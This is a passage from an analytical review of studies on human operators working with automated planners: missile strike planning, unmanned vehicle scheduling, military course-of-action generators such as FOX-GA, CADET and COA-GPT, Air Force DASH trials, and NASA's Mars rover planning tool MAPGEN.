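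The three sequences that TRACS had identified also showed no significant change, even though calls to Automatch rose and one of the sequences includes such a call. One possible reason is that a single extra call is a small part of everything a person clicks on in five minutes. Another is that hurried participants may press the button without first selecting a criterion, or accept the result without evaluating it, and so not complete the full sequence.

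Boussemart and colleagues attributed the lack of change partly to too little training. In the first three and a half minutes, participants performed better in whichever scenario they did second, so they were still learning. Several said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight. The experiment therefore shows that people new to a program may not change how they work within 90 seconds. The researchers note that Navy strike planners, who are trained officers, may behave differently.

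### Participants who refused the program and one who corrected it

Some participants would not use Automatch. They didn't like relying on an algorithm they did not know, and the researchers had told everyone during training that its plans would be correct but probably not the best. These participants usually felt they could do better by hand, and most said that learning the feature was not worth the effort. The researchers had the impression, which they did not test statistically, that the change of orders was hardest for these participants because they had been pursuing the best possible plan and now had to work out a new one.

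The study's incentives may have encouraged participants to refuse the program. Each participant received $10, and only the best performer won a $60 gift certificate. Someone trying to win has a reason to reject a plan described as less than optimal, but a planner who only needs an adequate plan before a deadline does not. The refusals show that people don't necessarily use a program just because it is available, though more participants might have used this one if the researchers had described it differently.

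An experienced US Air Force officer who had designed flight plans with a computer's help for years took the opposite view and considered the program's plan good enough, though not perfect. Participants who started from the program's plan still tried to improve it, but usually made limited changes because they did not know the data well. Someone who starts from a finished plan may not know enough to see what is wrong with it, because they have not had to look at the missiles and missions to match them by hand. The airline pilots who accepted a finished route without zooming in on the storm had a similar difficulty.

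The participant with the best score in the scenario with changed orders said that he trusted the algorithm and thought it good enough. After the new orders arrived, he called Automatch and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. According to the researchers, that change put him ahead of the other participants. If the plan had 20 matches, the two he changed would make up 10% of it. A count of matches would also leave out his recognition that the new orders called for a new plan.

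This was one person in one session, and there was no comparison group that accepted Automatch's plan untouched. Still, his case shows that someone can trust a program and also contribute to the plan. Automatch gave him a complete plan almost immediately, and he spent the remaining seconds on the part he could improve, while participants who had refused its help were still rebuilding their plans.

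## Replanning missions for several unmanned vehicles

An operator supervising unmanned vehicles has to revise the plan while the vehicles are carrying it out, whereas the strike planners dealt with a single change of orders before any missile was launched. Cummings's laboratory at MIT studied this kind of supervision with a simulator called OPS-USERS, in which an automated planner keeps producing new schedules and the operator decides which to adopt.

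### Four vehicles, one operator and an auction

The operator supervises a boat and three aircraft, one of which carries weapons. The vehicles search an area of land and water for moving targets, track them, and destroy the hostile ones. Only the operator can identify a target as hostile, friendly or unknown, or approve a weapon launch. The operator can also mark regions on a map for the vehicles to search. Orders and intelligence arrive in a chat window.

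The operator cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. When the operator accepts a plan, the vehicles receive a list of tasks in order of priority and divide it by auction. Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe this auction in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. Each vehicle first bids on the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan, and the bid is the size of that gain. Neighbouring vehicles then exchange bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. These two steps repeat until no two vehicles hold the same task. The vehicles can also trade tasks without waiting for the operator.

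When the planner finds a schedule that scores at least 5% better than the current one (63 against 60, for example), a button flashes green and a sound plays. The operator may ignore this prompt, or press the button without being prompted.

The button opens a comparison screen with diagrams of the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal. The operator can make a what-if query by dragging an unassigned task into the working schedule's diagram, and the planner tries to build a schedule that includes the task. Sometimes it can't, because there are too few vehicles. The operator then accepts the working schedule or cancels and keeps the current one.

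An operator who accepts as soon as this screen opens has only approved the machine's plan. To contribute anything, the operator has to take extra steps, all of which start from that plan. The same was true for the airline pilots who started with a suggested route.

### Answering the planner's prompts

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates of replanning. Rapid replanning could overload operators and lower the whole system's performance. Operators who ignored the planner's prompts and forced rapid replans of their own also performed worse. People who played video games tended to work with the planner more and did better, while those with negative attitudes towards unmanned aircraft did worse.

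The researchers controlled the replanning rate, so the experiment is good evidence that rapid replanning causes trouble. It is weaker evidence that ignoring prompts causes trouble, because the operators chose whether to respond. An operator who is already falling behind has less time to respond to a flashing button, and gamers may have been quicker with the controls. Cummings and colleagues still conclude that operators who ignore prompts and force replans add to their own workload and keep the vehicles from working at full capacity.

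Forcing a replan is also weak evidence that the operator contributed to the plan. The operator takes over the timing, which makes them more of a moderator in Cummings and Bruni's terms, but the resulting schedule is still the planner's unless the operator then changes it.

A follow-up, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), let operators change how often they were prompted to replan. The prompts again started at one of three rates. Most operators changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they had started with. The starting rate still affected how the missions went, perhaps because some operators left it alone or took a while to change it.

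Replanning more often led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best interval therefore depends on how much tracking matters compared with destroying targets. An operator who slows the prompts may be protecting tracking or may only want fewer interruptions, and the setting is the same either way.

### Letting operators change the planner's objective

The original planner's fixed objective function favored schedules that assigned many tasks, weighted by priority, and wasted little time between them. Clare's thesis tested letting operators change the function during a mission. They could choose among five quantities: area covered, completion of the operator's own search tasks, tracking, destruction of hostile targets, and fuel economy. Selected quantities had a weight of 1 and unselected ones 0.05, except destruction, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that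 the planner would not schedule unwanted strikes.

Selecting one more quantity can reverse the planner's choice, as an invented example shows. Schedule A scores 0.8 for area covered and 0.3 for tracking, and schedule B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose the planner adds up the scores, with a weight of 1 for selected quantities and 0.05 for the others, and the schedules are equal on everything else. If the operator selects only area covered, A gets 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.815 and B gets 0.545, so the planner proposes A. If the operator also selects tracking, A gets 1.1 and B gets 1.4, so the planner proposes B.

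Thirty students and researchers, only one of whom had served in the military, formed three groups of ten. One group had the fixed formula, one could select a single priority at a time, and one could select any combination. Everybody flew two 20-minute missions, and the orders stayed the same in one and changed every five minutes in the other.

| Measure | Mission | Fixed formula | One priority | Any combination |
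|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Constant orders | 72% | 87% | 84% |
| | Changing orders | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | Constant orders | 80% | 75% | 95% |
| | Changing orders | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | Constant orders | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| | Changing orders | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Changes of priority per mission | Both | None possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |

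The groups did not differ significantly in the area they covered, the targets they found, how long they tracked them or the hostile targets they destroyed. The people who could combine priorities were more confident, rated their own performance higher and answered more questions about the mission correctly, which Clare takes as a sign of better situation awareness. They were no more satisfied with the planner's schedules than the others were.

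The confidence result is better supported than the awareness result. Clare counted about 36 statistical tests in the experiment and calculated that a result would need p < 0.0014 to remain significant after correcting for that many. The ratings of confidence and performance meet that threshold, but the awareness results don't. Participants also answered only two questions about each mission, so the gap between 70% and 95% under changing orders is the difference between 14 and 19 correct answers out of 20.

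The performance result also doesn't prove that the control made no difference. Under constant orders, people with the fixed formula found 15 percentage points fewer targets than people who could set one priority. Clare combined the two missions in one test and found no significant difference. A test on the constant-orders mission alone, calculated from the published averages and spreads, gives p of about 0.005, but picking out the widest gap after seeing the results often produces a small p-value. The one-priority group did significantly better than the fixed-formula group on a separate measure that rewarded finding targets early.

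### A rejection that one click could prevent

In the mission with changing orders, operators were told to destroy nothing for the first ten minutes. Those with adjustable priorities could leave destruction unselected. The fixed formula kept producing strikes, and operators using it could stop a strike only by refusing it when the approval window opened. All ten of them refused at least once, and nine refused at least twice. The other twenty operators refused once in total across all their missions.

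Both sets of operators were passing on the same order. The fixed group did so by rejecting individual strikes after the planner had produced its schedule, while the others did so beforehand. A count of rejected proposals would be misleading, because it would make the fixed group look the most independent. Rejecting a strike also relabelled the target as unknown, and many people never changed it back, so Clare had to leave the fixed group out of the comparison of targets destroyed.

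Three of the ten people in the one-priority group destroyed a hostile target during the ban, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare is unsure whether inexperience, training or the interface was the cause. Because members could express only part of their orders at a time, they had to keep switching priorities, and they made more than twice as many changes as the group that could combine priorities. Four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

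The number of changes is a bad measure of how much people guided the planner, because 12 changes that each expressed a combination of priorities may have conveyed more than 28 that each expressed one.

The one-priority group changed the formula in 66.8% of its sessions on the comparison screen, and the group that could combine priorities did so in 35.5%. The averages imply roughly 30 sessions per mission, or one about every 40 seconds. When the second group left the formula alone, its members may have tried what-if queries, accepted the proposal at once, or cancelled. The simulator recorded every action, but Clare's results include no totals for any of the three.

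In Clare's statistical model, each additional change to the formula during a mission was associated with 1.2 percentage points more area coverage, while one more change per session was associated with 38 points less. He suggests that people who changed the formula sparingly had more time to watch the map. But total changes equal the number of sessions multiplied by the changes per session, so someone with a high total and a low rate opened the screen often. The extra coverage may have come from frequent replanning and had little to do with the formula.

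Fifty-three percent of participants wrote that they wanted to assign vehicles to tasks themselves. Clare points out that the plans may have accounted for things they overlooked, such as a vehicle's need to refuel. One participant, who could combine priorities, wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Like the people who exaggerated their answers to steer an optimizer, this operator had input for the planner but no direct way to give it.

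The planner flew no missions alone in the experiment, so the results cannot show what people added. Clare and colleagues leave open whether the operators improved the system beyond what it could have achieved alone with better weights. Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) addressed part of this question with a similar planner in *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. They found that human help did not significantly improve tasks that needed precise and rapid calculation, but concluded that such missions still have a role for both people and automation.

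### When the score favours agreement

These experiments cast doubt on any study that finds people did worse when they departed from the machine's plan. If a planner always finds the schedule that scores highest by its own formula, no other schedule can score higher. Grading operators by that formula can then make even a justified departure look like a loss, as meeting the baker's 7:20 deadline did when only driving time counted.

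In the experiment by Forest and colleagues, which comes close to this case, the best-scoring plans came from an interface without adjustable weights. Participants still gave their highest rating to the interface that let them control the formula most, found adjusting the weights more intuitive, and trusted the resulting plans more. The formula had five factors: target value, risk, distance, mission time and the share of missiles used. The grade covered only target value and mission time, so participants who accepted a longer mission to reduce risk lost points for the added time and gained none for the lower risk.

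However, the instructions had stressed those two factors, so the grade does show that people strayed from them. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether a commander giving those instructions would have wanted a safer, slower mission, and the experiment had no such commander to consult.

The doubt applies less to the study of ignored prompts. Researchers can use OPS-USERS to grade operators on mission results, such as how many targets they find, and a plan with a high score may still find few. But the score and the results overlap considerably, because Clare and colleagues chose their five quantities to correspond directly to the measures on which they would judge the operators.

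Operators can also err by agreeing with the planner, and detecting this requires a standard outside the planner's formula. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, describe a trial by Dunlap and colleagues in which armed drones proposed plans that the operator could accept, reject or replace. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began accepting them automatically. With more automation, they attacked more things that were not targets. Judged by agreement alone, this would have looked like smooth cooperation. Similarly, the three operators who broke the ban on strikes had approved what the planner proposed, and their mistake was clear from the written orders.

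The suspicion about such scores is correct if the planner finds the best schedule by its own formula and the grade uses that formula. Most planners in these studies use heuristics and can miss the best schedule, so a person can score higher than the planner on the planner's own formula. This happened with a planner built in Munich.

### Two planners behind one pilot

*The MMP*, by Strenzke and Schulte, describes a mixed-initiative mission planner from the German armed forces university in Munich. Its user commands a transport helicopter and directs three drones from the cockpit. The helicopter has to carry troops across the front line through corridors that open at set times, and the drones scout the routes and landing site ahead of it. Threats appear during the flight, and a second transport order arrives after the first delivery, so the commander has to replan.

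The MIT operators began with the machine's schedule, whereas the Munich commander writes the plan, adding drone tasks one at a time. The software stays in the background unless it detects a problem, such as a drone that will soon have nothing to do, and then displays a warning. The commander can request a proposal and accept or reject it.

To detect problems, the system runs two copies of the same planner:

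- The constrained copy treats the tasks that the commander has entered as fixed and fills in the rest. The result is the machine's guess at the plan the commander has in mind.
- The free copy ignores those tasks and plans the whole mission from the orders alone.

Both copies use the same cost formula, which covers risk to the crew and aircraft, violations of the mission order, and flight length. If the commander's version costs much more than the free one, the software has reason to suggest a new plan. Strenzke and Schulte give a 20-second wait and a cost difference of 10,000 as example values. At the time of their first trial, the software suggested single tasks and offered complete plans only in special cases.

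Every plan open to the constrained copy is also open to the free one, so the free copy would never do worse if both could search all the possibilities. In one published example, however, the plan containing the human's tasks became the better of the two after 16 seconds. The free copy had missed a plan that the human's tasks led the constrained copy to find. Like the marks in human-guided search, the tasks narrowed the possibilities to a region worth exploring.

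Strenzke and Schulte conclude that human planning was more effective than the machine's in this case. It is a single case, and chance played a part, because each copy of the planner runs twelve searches from different random starting points. Strenzke and Schulte also name a weakness that would produce such cases. The planner could return routes that were longer than necessary, and it took a long time to correct them, though a person could easily see the problem on the map.

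Four German Army helicopter pilots took part in the first trial. Each flew two training missions with the assistant, two missions without it and two more with it. In questionnaires, the pilots found the proposed tasks rather useful and thought the tasks lowered the workload slightly. The assisted missions came last, so practice may account for some of these favourable ratings. Strenzke's (2019) dissertation on the same planner, *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, reports that eight Army aviators judged the planner's advice more useful than hindering. Strenzke relies mainly on their opinions because eight people are too few for firm statistics.

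### Starting the solver from a person's plan

*Interplay of Human and AI Solvers on a Planning Problem*, a Swedish experiment by Ameri, Miloradović and colleagues, tested the Munich observation on a larger scale. Sixteen volunteers planned missions for underwater vehicles, trying to finish each mission as early as possible. Each task required certain equipment, such as a camera or a sonar. The volunteers planned from scratch in three of the six problems and tried to improve a finished plan in the other three. A solver then worked on the same problems, either alone or starting from the volunteers' plans.

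The solver alone beat the volunteers on every problem except the medium-sized replanning one, with 21 tasks, where there was no significant difference. On that problem, combining the two by starting the solver from people's plans was clearly better than either alone. It lowered the median cost by about 9% compared with the solver alone, from 54,000 to 49,000. The combination also did better on the largest problems of both kinds, which had 32 tasks. It made no difference on the smallest ones, probably because the solver had already found the best plan.

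The solver alone was at a disadvantage in the replanning problems because it always started from the same finished plan. It ended at nearly the same cost each time, with a solution that its small changes could not improve. The volunteers' plans gave it many different starting points. Randomly scrambled copies of the finished plan might have done the same, but the researchers did not try them. They did use random starts for the problems planned from scratch, where the human plans brought a significant gain only on the largest. Ameri and colleagues also expect that a solver with more computing time would close most of the gap.

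Some of the volunteers' plans were invalid, for instance because they left out a task. On the medium-sized planning problem, a good share of these invalid plans led the solver to the best solutions found. Counting only accepted plans would have missed these contributions.

Ameri and colleagues measured how far the solver moved from each starting plan by counting the positions in the task list that had changed. The solver typically changed fewer positions when it started from a person's plan than from a random one, which suggests that more of the person's plan survived. However, the count can overstate how much the solver changed. If a volunteer's list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the solver moves the last task to the front, the result is 5, 1, 2, 3, 4. All five positions have changed, although the other four tasks are still in the volunteer's order.

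## Military tools that generate courses of action

In the Swedish experiment, a solver did better on larger problems when it started from a person's plan. Some military planning tools also start with a person's plan, expanding one that an officer has drawn. Others generate several plans, and the officer chooses among them. Armies call each candidate plan a course of action, and a staff normally prepares several before its commander picks one.

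### Several plans for one mission

*The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), an article from the US Army's research laboratory and its partners, summarises the seven-step planning process that the Army teaches. The staff receives a mission, analyses it and develops courses of action. It wargames these, working through each one move by move against what the enemy might do, then compares them and asks the commander to approve one. Finally, it writes the orders.

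A course of action begins as a sketch on a map with a short written statement, for example that one task force will attack along a certain route to destroy a certain battalion. According to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016), a commander typically develops at least three, which should differ in something important, such as where the main effort goes. A staff of three or four then spends two to eight hours working out the details of each. They record these in a synchronization matrix, a chart with time periods across the top and kinds of activity, such as movement, supply and intelligence, down the side.

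The main idea of a plan can be written in a few lines, and most of the work comes afterwards. Hayes and Schlabach (1998), in *FOX-GA*, estimate that a staff needs 10 to 15 minutes to wargame one friendly plan against one enemy plan by hand. Wargaming three friendly plans against six enemy plans, which makes 18 pairs, would therefore take three to four and a half hours. Staffs short of time sometimes explore only one plan. A tool can help them by supplying more ideas or by working out the details of an idea they already have.

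### FOX-GA: a varied list from the program

FOX-GA proposes courses of action using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of solutions, combines pairs of them and retains the best of each generation. The program represents each course of action as a string of 36 binary digits, which record ten properties of the plan, including which units go down which corridor and what would trigger the use of the reserve. The strings can represent about 45 billion valid plans.

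The program starts with random plans. To combine two, it cuts both strings at the same random point, swaps the tails, and occasionally flips a digit. It then simulates each new plan against six scripted enemy plans and scores it by the average result. The deliberately crude simulator reduces the terrain to a few corridors and the lines across them where an enemy could defend, so the program can score 3,000 plans a minute.

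A standard genetic algorithm tends to produce near-copies of one good plan, so an officer has no real choice. Hayes and Schlabach found that officers regard two plans as different when the units are distributed differently among the corridors, so their program treats each distribution as a separate family. When two plans produce two offspring, the program keeps the best of the four and then the best one from any other family. For example, the parents might score 80 and 70, and the offspring 78 and 60. If the 78 belongs to the same family as the 80 and the 70 does not, the program keeps the 80 and the 70.

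The program shows the officer 10 to 20 plans that it has generated, and the officer keeps three to five for further work. The officer can guide the search by setting an acceptable level of risk or choosing whether the score emphasises enemy losses or captured ground. An officer who dislikes the results can change these settings and run the program again.

A plan with a high average score can still do very badly against one enemy plan. A plan that scores 90 against five enemy plans and 10 against the sixth averages about 77, so it ranks above a plan that scores 75 against all six. A commander who thinks the enemy will probably use the sixth plan would want the plan that scores 75, but can choose it only if it is also on the list.

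Hayes and Schlabach compared FOX-GA with two simpler search methods. One of these produced plans from 45 families and FOX-GA from only 23, but FOX-GA's plans were better within any given family. They reported that demonstrations to military users were promising, and they had scheduled a detailed user evaluation for the summer of 1998. The published results show that FOX-GA can produce good, varied plans by its own scoring, but not what officers would do with them.

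### Weasel: listing what the enemy might do

FOX-GA used six fixed enemy plans. A related program, Weasel, generates enemy plans for analysts, who need them to test their own side's plans. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that they watched analysts at work and found that even experts overlooked relevant enemy options. Some could not keep every constraint in mind while considering the options, and others held on to an assumption after the situation had changed.

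An analyst using Weasel starts by entering assumptions, rather than a plan, about the enemy's mission, its units and how far it has advanced. The analyst also selects the rules of behaviour that the enemy is likely to follow. The program then lists every arrangement of units that fits these assumptions and rules, and the analyst can edit the arrangements by dragging units.

To see how much the ticked rules matter, suppose the enemy has three identical platoons to defend a north valley and a south valley.

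| Rules the analyst ticks | Arrangements the program lists (north, south) |
|---|---|
| None | 3 and 0; 2 and 1; 1 and 2; 0 and 3 |
| The enemy covers both valleys | 2 and 1; 1 and 2 |
| The enemy leaves no platoon alone | 3 and 0; 0 and 3 |
| Both rules | None |

An analyst who selects only the second rule will never see an option in which the enemy defends both valleys, even though the program has applied the rule correctly and the list looks complete.

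Hayes and colleagues tested Weasel with 18 members of the US forces, five of them experts with at least six years' experience. Each participant worked on three scenarios, using a different procedure for each. In one procedure, participants wrote their own set of enemy plans and then chose between it and Weasel's. In another, they could revise their own set after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's set first. Two evaluators with Army experience scored every set from 1 to 10 and agreed closely. Hayes and colleagues do not report that the evaluators were blind to the source of each set.

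Scores were significantly higher with Weasel's help (p = 0.018). The 13 less experienced participants improved clearly. The five experts' scores did not change significantly, but the group was too small for a firm test. Two of the three procedures gave participants a second look at their own work, which may account for some of the gain.

In the third scenario, Weasel's list left out every option in which the enemy covered all the approaches. One participant left out these options when working by hand, and more did so after seeing the list. Hayes and colleagues say in one sentence that three people did so with the list, but imply five in the next. They also report that three of the five were experts, so experience did not prevent the omission.

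This scenario also bears on whether a late proposal does less harm than an early one, which the flight-planning experiments left open. Of the five people who repeated Weasel's mistake, four had written their own set first. However, two of the three procedures began that way, so three or four of the five would be expected by chance. The numbers are too small to show whether writing one's own set first helps, but there is no sign that it prevented the error.

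### An officer's drawing as the input

Other developers began with the officer's own idea and needed a way to get it into the computer. *Qualitative Spatial Reasoning about Sketch Maps* (Forbus, Usher and Chapman, 2003) reports that commanders insisted they did not want mice and menus. They sketched plans for their staff and wanted to do the same with software.

In the resulting approach, nuSketch, the officer presses a button for a type of unit or route and then draws it, so the program doesn't have to guess what a shape means. It can therefore handle complicated shapes, and an officer can stop to talk to a colleague halfway through a line without confusing it. The program stores each item as a battalion or an axis of attack instead of as ink, so other programs can use the drawing. *Sketching for Military Courses of Action Diagrams*, by Forbus, Usher and Chapman, describes a later version,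 nuSketch Battlespace. When a sketching tool of this kind is used on its own for input, the whole plan comes from the officer.

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, can build on such a sketch. The officer typically enters between 2 and 20 high-level tasks, including what the enemy is expected to do. CADET breaks these into smaller tasks, about 10 to 20 at a time, and after each round it assigns units, times and routes and estimates losses and supplies. It also plans for the enemy's response. For example, one of its rules is that when a unit has to pass through another's lines, enemy artillery within range may fire on it. CADET adds that attack to the plan, followed by friendly tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It stops after the countermove because anything further would be too speculative. The program can produce a plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds.

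Kott and colleagues decided against methods from game theory, partly because these would generate a strategy automatically, whereas the tool was supposed to follow the officer's. They also put less emphasis on the back-and-forth style of mixed-initiative planning, which they considered slow and poorly understood. Users could expand the plan in small steps and intervene between them, but typically did so only a few times. Once they trusted the program, they had it expand the whole plan, then edited the result.

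If two tasks cannot both happen on time, CADET finishes the plan anyway and highlights the conflict for the officer. Kott and colleagues had found that officers could often fix such conflicts with knowledge the program lacked, or were willing to accept the risk. Sometimes a conflict in the detailed plan showed the officer that the original sketch needed to change.

An officer who enters 20 tasks and gets back 500 actions has supplied 4% of the plan's steps, but the other 96% carry out the officer's idea. With FOX-GA, the program generates the plan, and its users may later write hundreds of detailed tasks to carry it out.

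### Nine judges who did not know the source

By 2002, Kott and colleagues had tested CADET against plans that Army staffs had made by hand in five exercises. For each exercise, CADET expanded the same course of action the staff had worked from. A retired Army officer then reviewed CADET's matrices and changed or deleted no more than 2% to 3% of the entries.

The researchers made two versions of every matrix, one that looked handmade and one that looked computer-made, without altering the substance. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four of the resulting 20 packages. Nobody told them how the plans had been made, and no judge saw two plans for the same exercise. A grade of 5 meant typical quality for current practice.

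| Plan | Looks handmade | Looks computer-made | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 | 4.4 |
| CADET, lightly edited | about 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

Kott and colleagues give the overall averages and the two averages for undisguised plans, and the "about" figures follow from these and the published range. The staffs' plans gained roughly a point when someone tidied their spelling and abbreviations, which is five times the overall difference between the staffs and CADET. That gain could be chance, since each version received only about nine evaluations. Even so, tidy presentation may matter as much to a judge as who did the planning.

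Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saves time without any loss of quality, but their data are too noisy to rule out a loss. Grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the results are consistent with CADET's plans being anywhere from a point and a half worse than the staffs' to a point better. Judges also disagreed about the same plan, and some disliked CADET's long matrices because they assumed that staff officers had wasted hours on the detail.

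The difference in time is much larger. CADET and its editor needed about 0.4 person-hours per plan, and a staff needed about 16, or 40 times as many. No plausible correction would close that gap, although both figures have limitations. The staff figure is an estimate by people who had taken part in or observed similar exercises. The CADET figure leaves out the time to enter the sketch, which was assumed to arrive in digital form.

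Since both sides began with the same sketch, the experiment compares how well they worked out the details of a plan. It does not test whether a program could have come up with the idea behind the plan.

### Eight officers with the whole set of tools

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a more realistic trial at Fort Leavenworth, which combined a nuSketch tool with CADET. Eight majors and lieutenant colonels, with 11 to 23 years of service, trained for four hours and split into two groups of four. (Kott and colleagues report two teams of eight.) On the second day, one group planned a brigade operation by hand while the other used the tools, and on the third day they swapped. Each group had to produce three sketched courses of action and a full matrix for the one it thought best.

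The officers edited 10% to 15% of the entries in the program's matrix, which Rasch and colleagues interpret as agreement with most of the plan. But they also report that the officers had difficulty understanding the matrix, which was unusually large and detailed. People who cannot follow a plan may leave its mistakes alone, so the low rate of edits could reflect confusion instead of agreement. The officers also wanted their changes to the matrix to update the sketch automatically, which the tools could not do. Anyone who had a better idea while reading the details had to go back and redraw the sketch.

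The two methods produced plans with roughly the same estimated losses and time to complete the mission. Rasch and colleagues suggest that the tools could shorten the analysis by several hours, but they do not claim that such a small trial is statistically valid. They refer to the CADET experiment for unbiased judging.

They also report no sign that the tools made plans less imaginative, because officers drew whatever course of action they liked. This supports having officers sketch first, but it does not support the further suggestion that faster analysis could encourage officers to try more unconventional ideas. Both groups had to produce exactly three sketches, so the trial could not show whether officers would use the time saved to draw a fourth.

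### Language models that write the first draft

Work on such tools continued after CADET. In slides from the MITRE Corporation, Dominguez (2020) presents an Army-sponsored recommender meant to support the analysis of courses of action, and describes that analysis as time-constrained, manual and largely subjective. Two years later, the Army article on mission planning still described a process whose overall approach included no AI guidance.

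With large language models, the program again produces the first draft. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system from the Army Research Laboratory that takes a commander's mission information, as text and images, along with excerpts from military doctrine, and returns complete courses of action within seconds. The commander reviews them and gives feedback, and the model revises them. Goecks compared the system with an expert human and with other AI methods in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

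In COA-GPT, as in FOX-GA, the program generates the first plan. The two differ mainly in how the officer can respond. FOX-GA's users could change a few settings, whereas a commander using COA-GPT can tell the language model in ordinary words to keep a unit back or use another bridge. Such feedback could amount to anything from a small edit to an entirely new plan, and the number of review rounds would not show which.

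### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force compared software with human planners in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most of the published figures come from Air Force press releases.

The second sprint, in August 2025, dealt with narrower problems than a full course of action. A U.S. Department of War press release states that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about as accurately as people. It also states that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines answered in under 10 seconds and created 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

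The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic official release with an official's more measured assessment at a conference days later. It also reports that the tests produced hallucinations, plausible outputs with no basis in fact.

The third sprint, in September 2025, was about courses of action. Canada and the United Kingdom took part, and ClearanceJobs' *The Air Force's Fastest Combat Weapon Isn't a Jet, It's AI* (2026) reports that there were seven teams, six from industry and one from an Air Force squadron. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, a U.S. Air Force press release, states that the software generated options in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. It also reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's.

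The comparison sets the best tool against typical human performance. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates how good a tool is. Suppose seven tools all had a true rate of 90%, and evaluators checked 30 options from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 97% by luck alone. The real tools may have differed a great deal, but a fair comparison would need the results for all of them or a second test of the winner. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports that Air Force training does not usually cover the complex, multi-service scenario used in the test. The planners may do better on missions they have practised.

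A commander also needs only one good plan. If each human option has a 48% chance of being viable, and the chances are independent, a staff that draws up three has an 86% chance of producing at least one viable plan. The true figure is probably lower, because a staff that misreads the situation will repeat the mistake in all three. The staff must also recognise which plan is viable. Still, the gap between 48% and 97% overstates how often a human staff would lack a usable plan.

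### From inventing options to filtering them

These DASH figures give the number of options or the share that passed a check, but not who originated the plan that a commander chose. A commander could look through 300 machine-made plans and pick the one that the staff had sketched beforehand, and the machine's total would still be 300. The total also doesn't measure the number of distinct ideas, since software without something like FOX-GA's families can fill a list with small variations on one plan.

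Long lists of courses of action change the officer's work. The second sprint's 6,000 solutions to 20 problems come to 300 per problem from each vendor. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for one problem. If 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid, and ten seconds is too short to tell which. At Hayes and Schlabach's rate, wargaming all 300 by hand against a single enemy plan would take at least 50 hours.

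In practice, a program has to shorten the list of plans before an officer chooses one. FOX-GA can score 3,000 plans in a minute and show the officer 20, so its scoring formula rejects the other 2,980. Officers make the final choice from those 20, but they cannot choose a plan that the formula undervalued, or see that it existed. Assessing how much officers contribute to such a system therefore requires looking at who set the scoring as well as who made the final choice.

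With CADET, the officer sketches a plan before the software elaborates it. CADET also produces far more material than a person could write in the time available, but all of it elaborates a plan the officer already had in mind, so the officer can check it against that plan. However, the result can be no better than the sketch, because CADET would never have suggested an alternative such as attacking down another valley, as FOX-GA might have.

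The two approaches can be combined. In the Weasel procedure, for example, participants wrote their own options and then revised them after seeing the program's. To find out who originated the chosen plan, a staff would have to save its own sketches before opening the program's list. The saved sketches would also show how often the program had repeated ideas the officers already had.

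## Spacecraft operations: planning for the Mars rovers and satellite ground stations

Most of the tools described so far ran in laboratories or in trials lasting a few days. As late as 2005, Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan remarked in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* that few successful mixed-initiative planners had been deployed. One of the few was MAPGEN, which NASA used from January 2004 to plan the work of its Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. The operations team made nearly 2,000 plans with MAPGEN and its companion tools in a little over two years, according to *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* (Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues, 2006).

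### One day's plan for a rover

A Martian day, or sol, is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. During the main mission, the team on the ground had 19.5 hours of each sol to turn the latest data into new commands. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, who helped to build the program, describe the cycle:

1. Scientists study the previous sol's data and request observations. They deliberately request more than the rover can do, so that none of its capacity goes to waste.
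2. They also state how the observations must relate to each other. In NASA's example, three images have to be an hour apart to measure a change in the atmosphere. The day's lead scientist and an engineer enter these conditions in a tool called the Constraint Editor.
3. An operator called the Tactical Activity Planner uses MAPGEN to combine the requests with engineering tasks. The plan must stay within the rover's energy supply and obey the flight rules, which forbid, for example, moving the arm while driving.
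4. Scientists and engineers criticise the plan at an approval meeting, where the operator has to defend it.
5. Engineers turn the approved plan into commands for the rover.

Scientists propose the observations. MAPGEN can add the supporting activities these require, and the operator decides, with the program's help, which observations to include and when to schedule them.

### Moving one activity while the program adjusts the others

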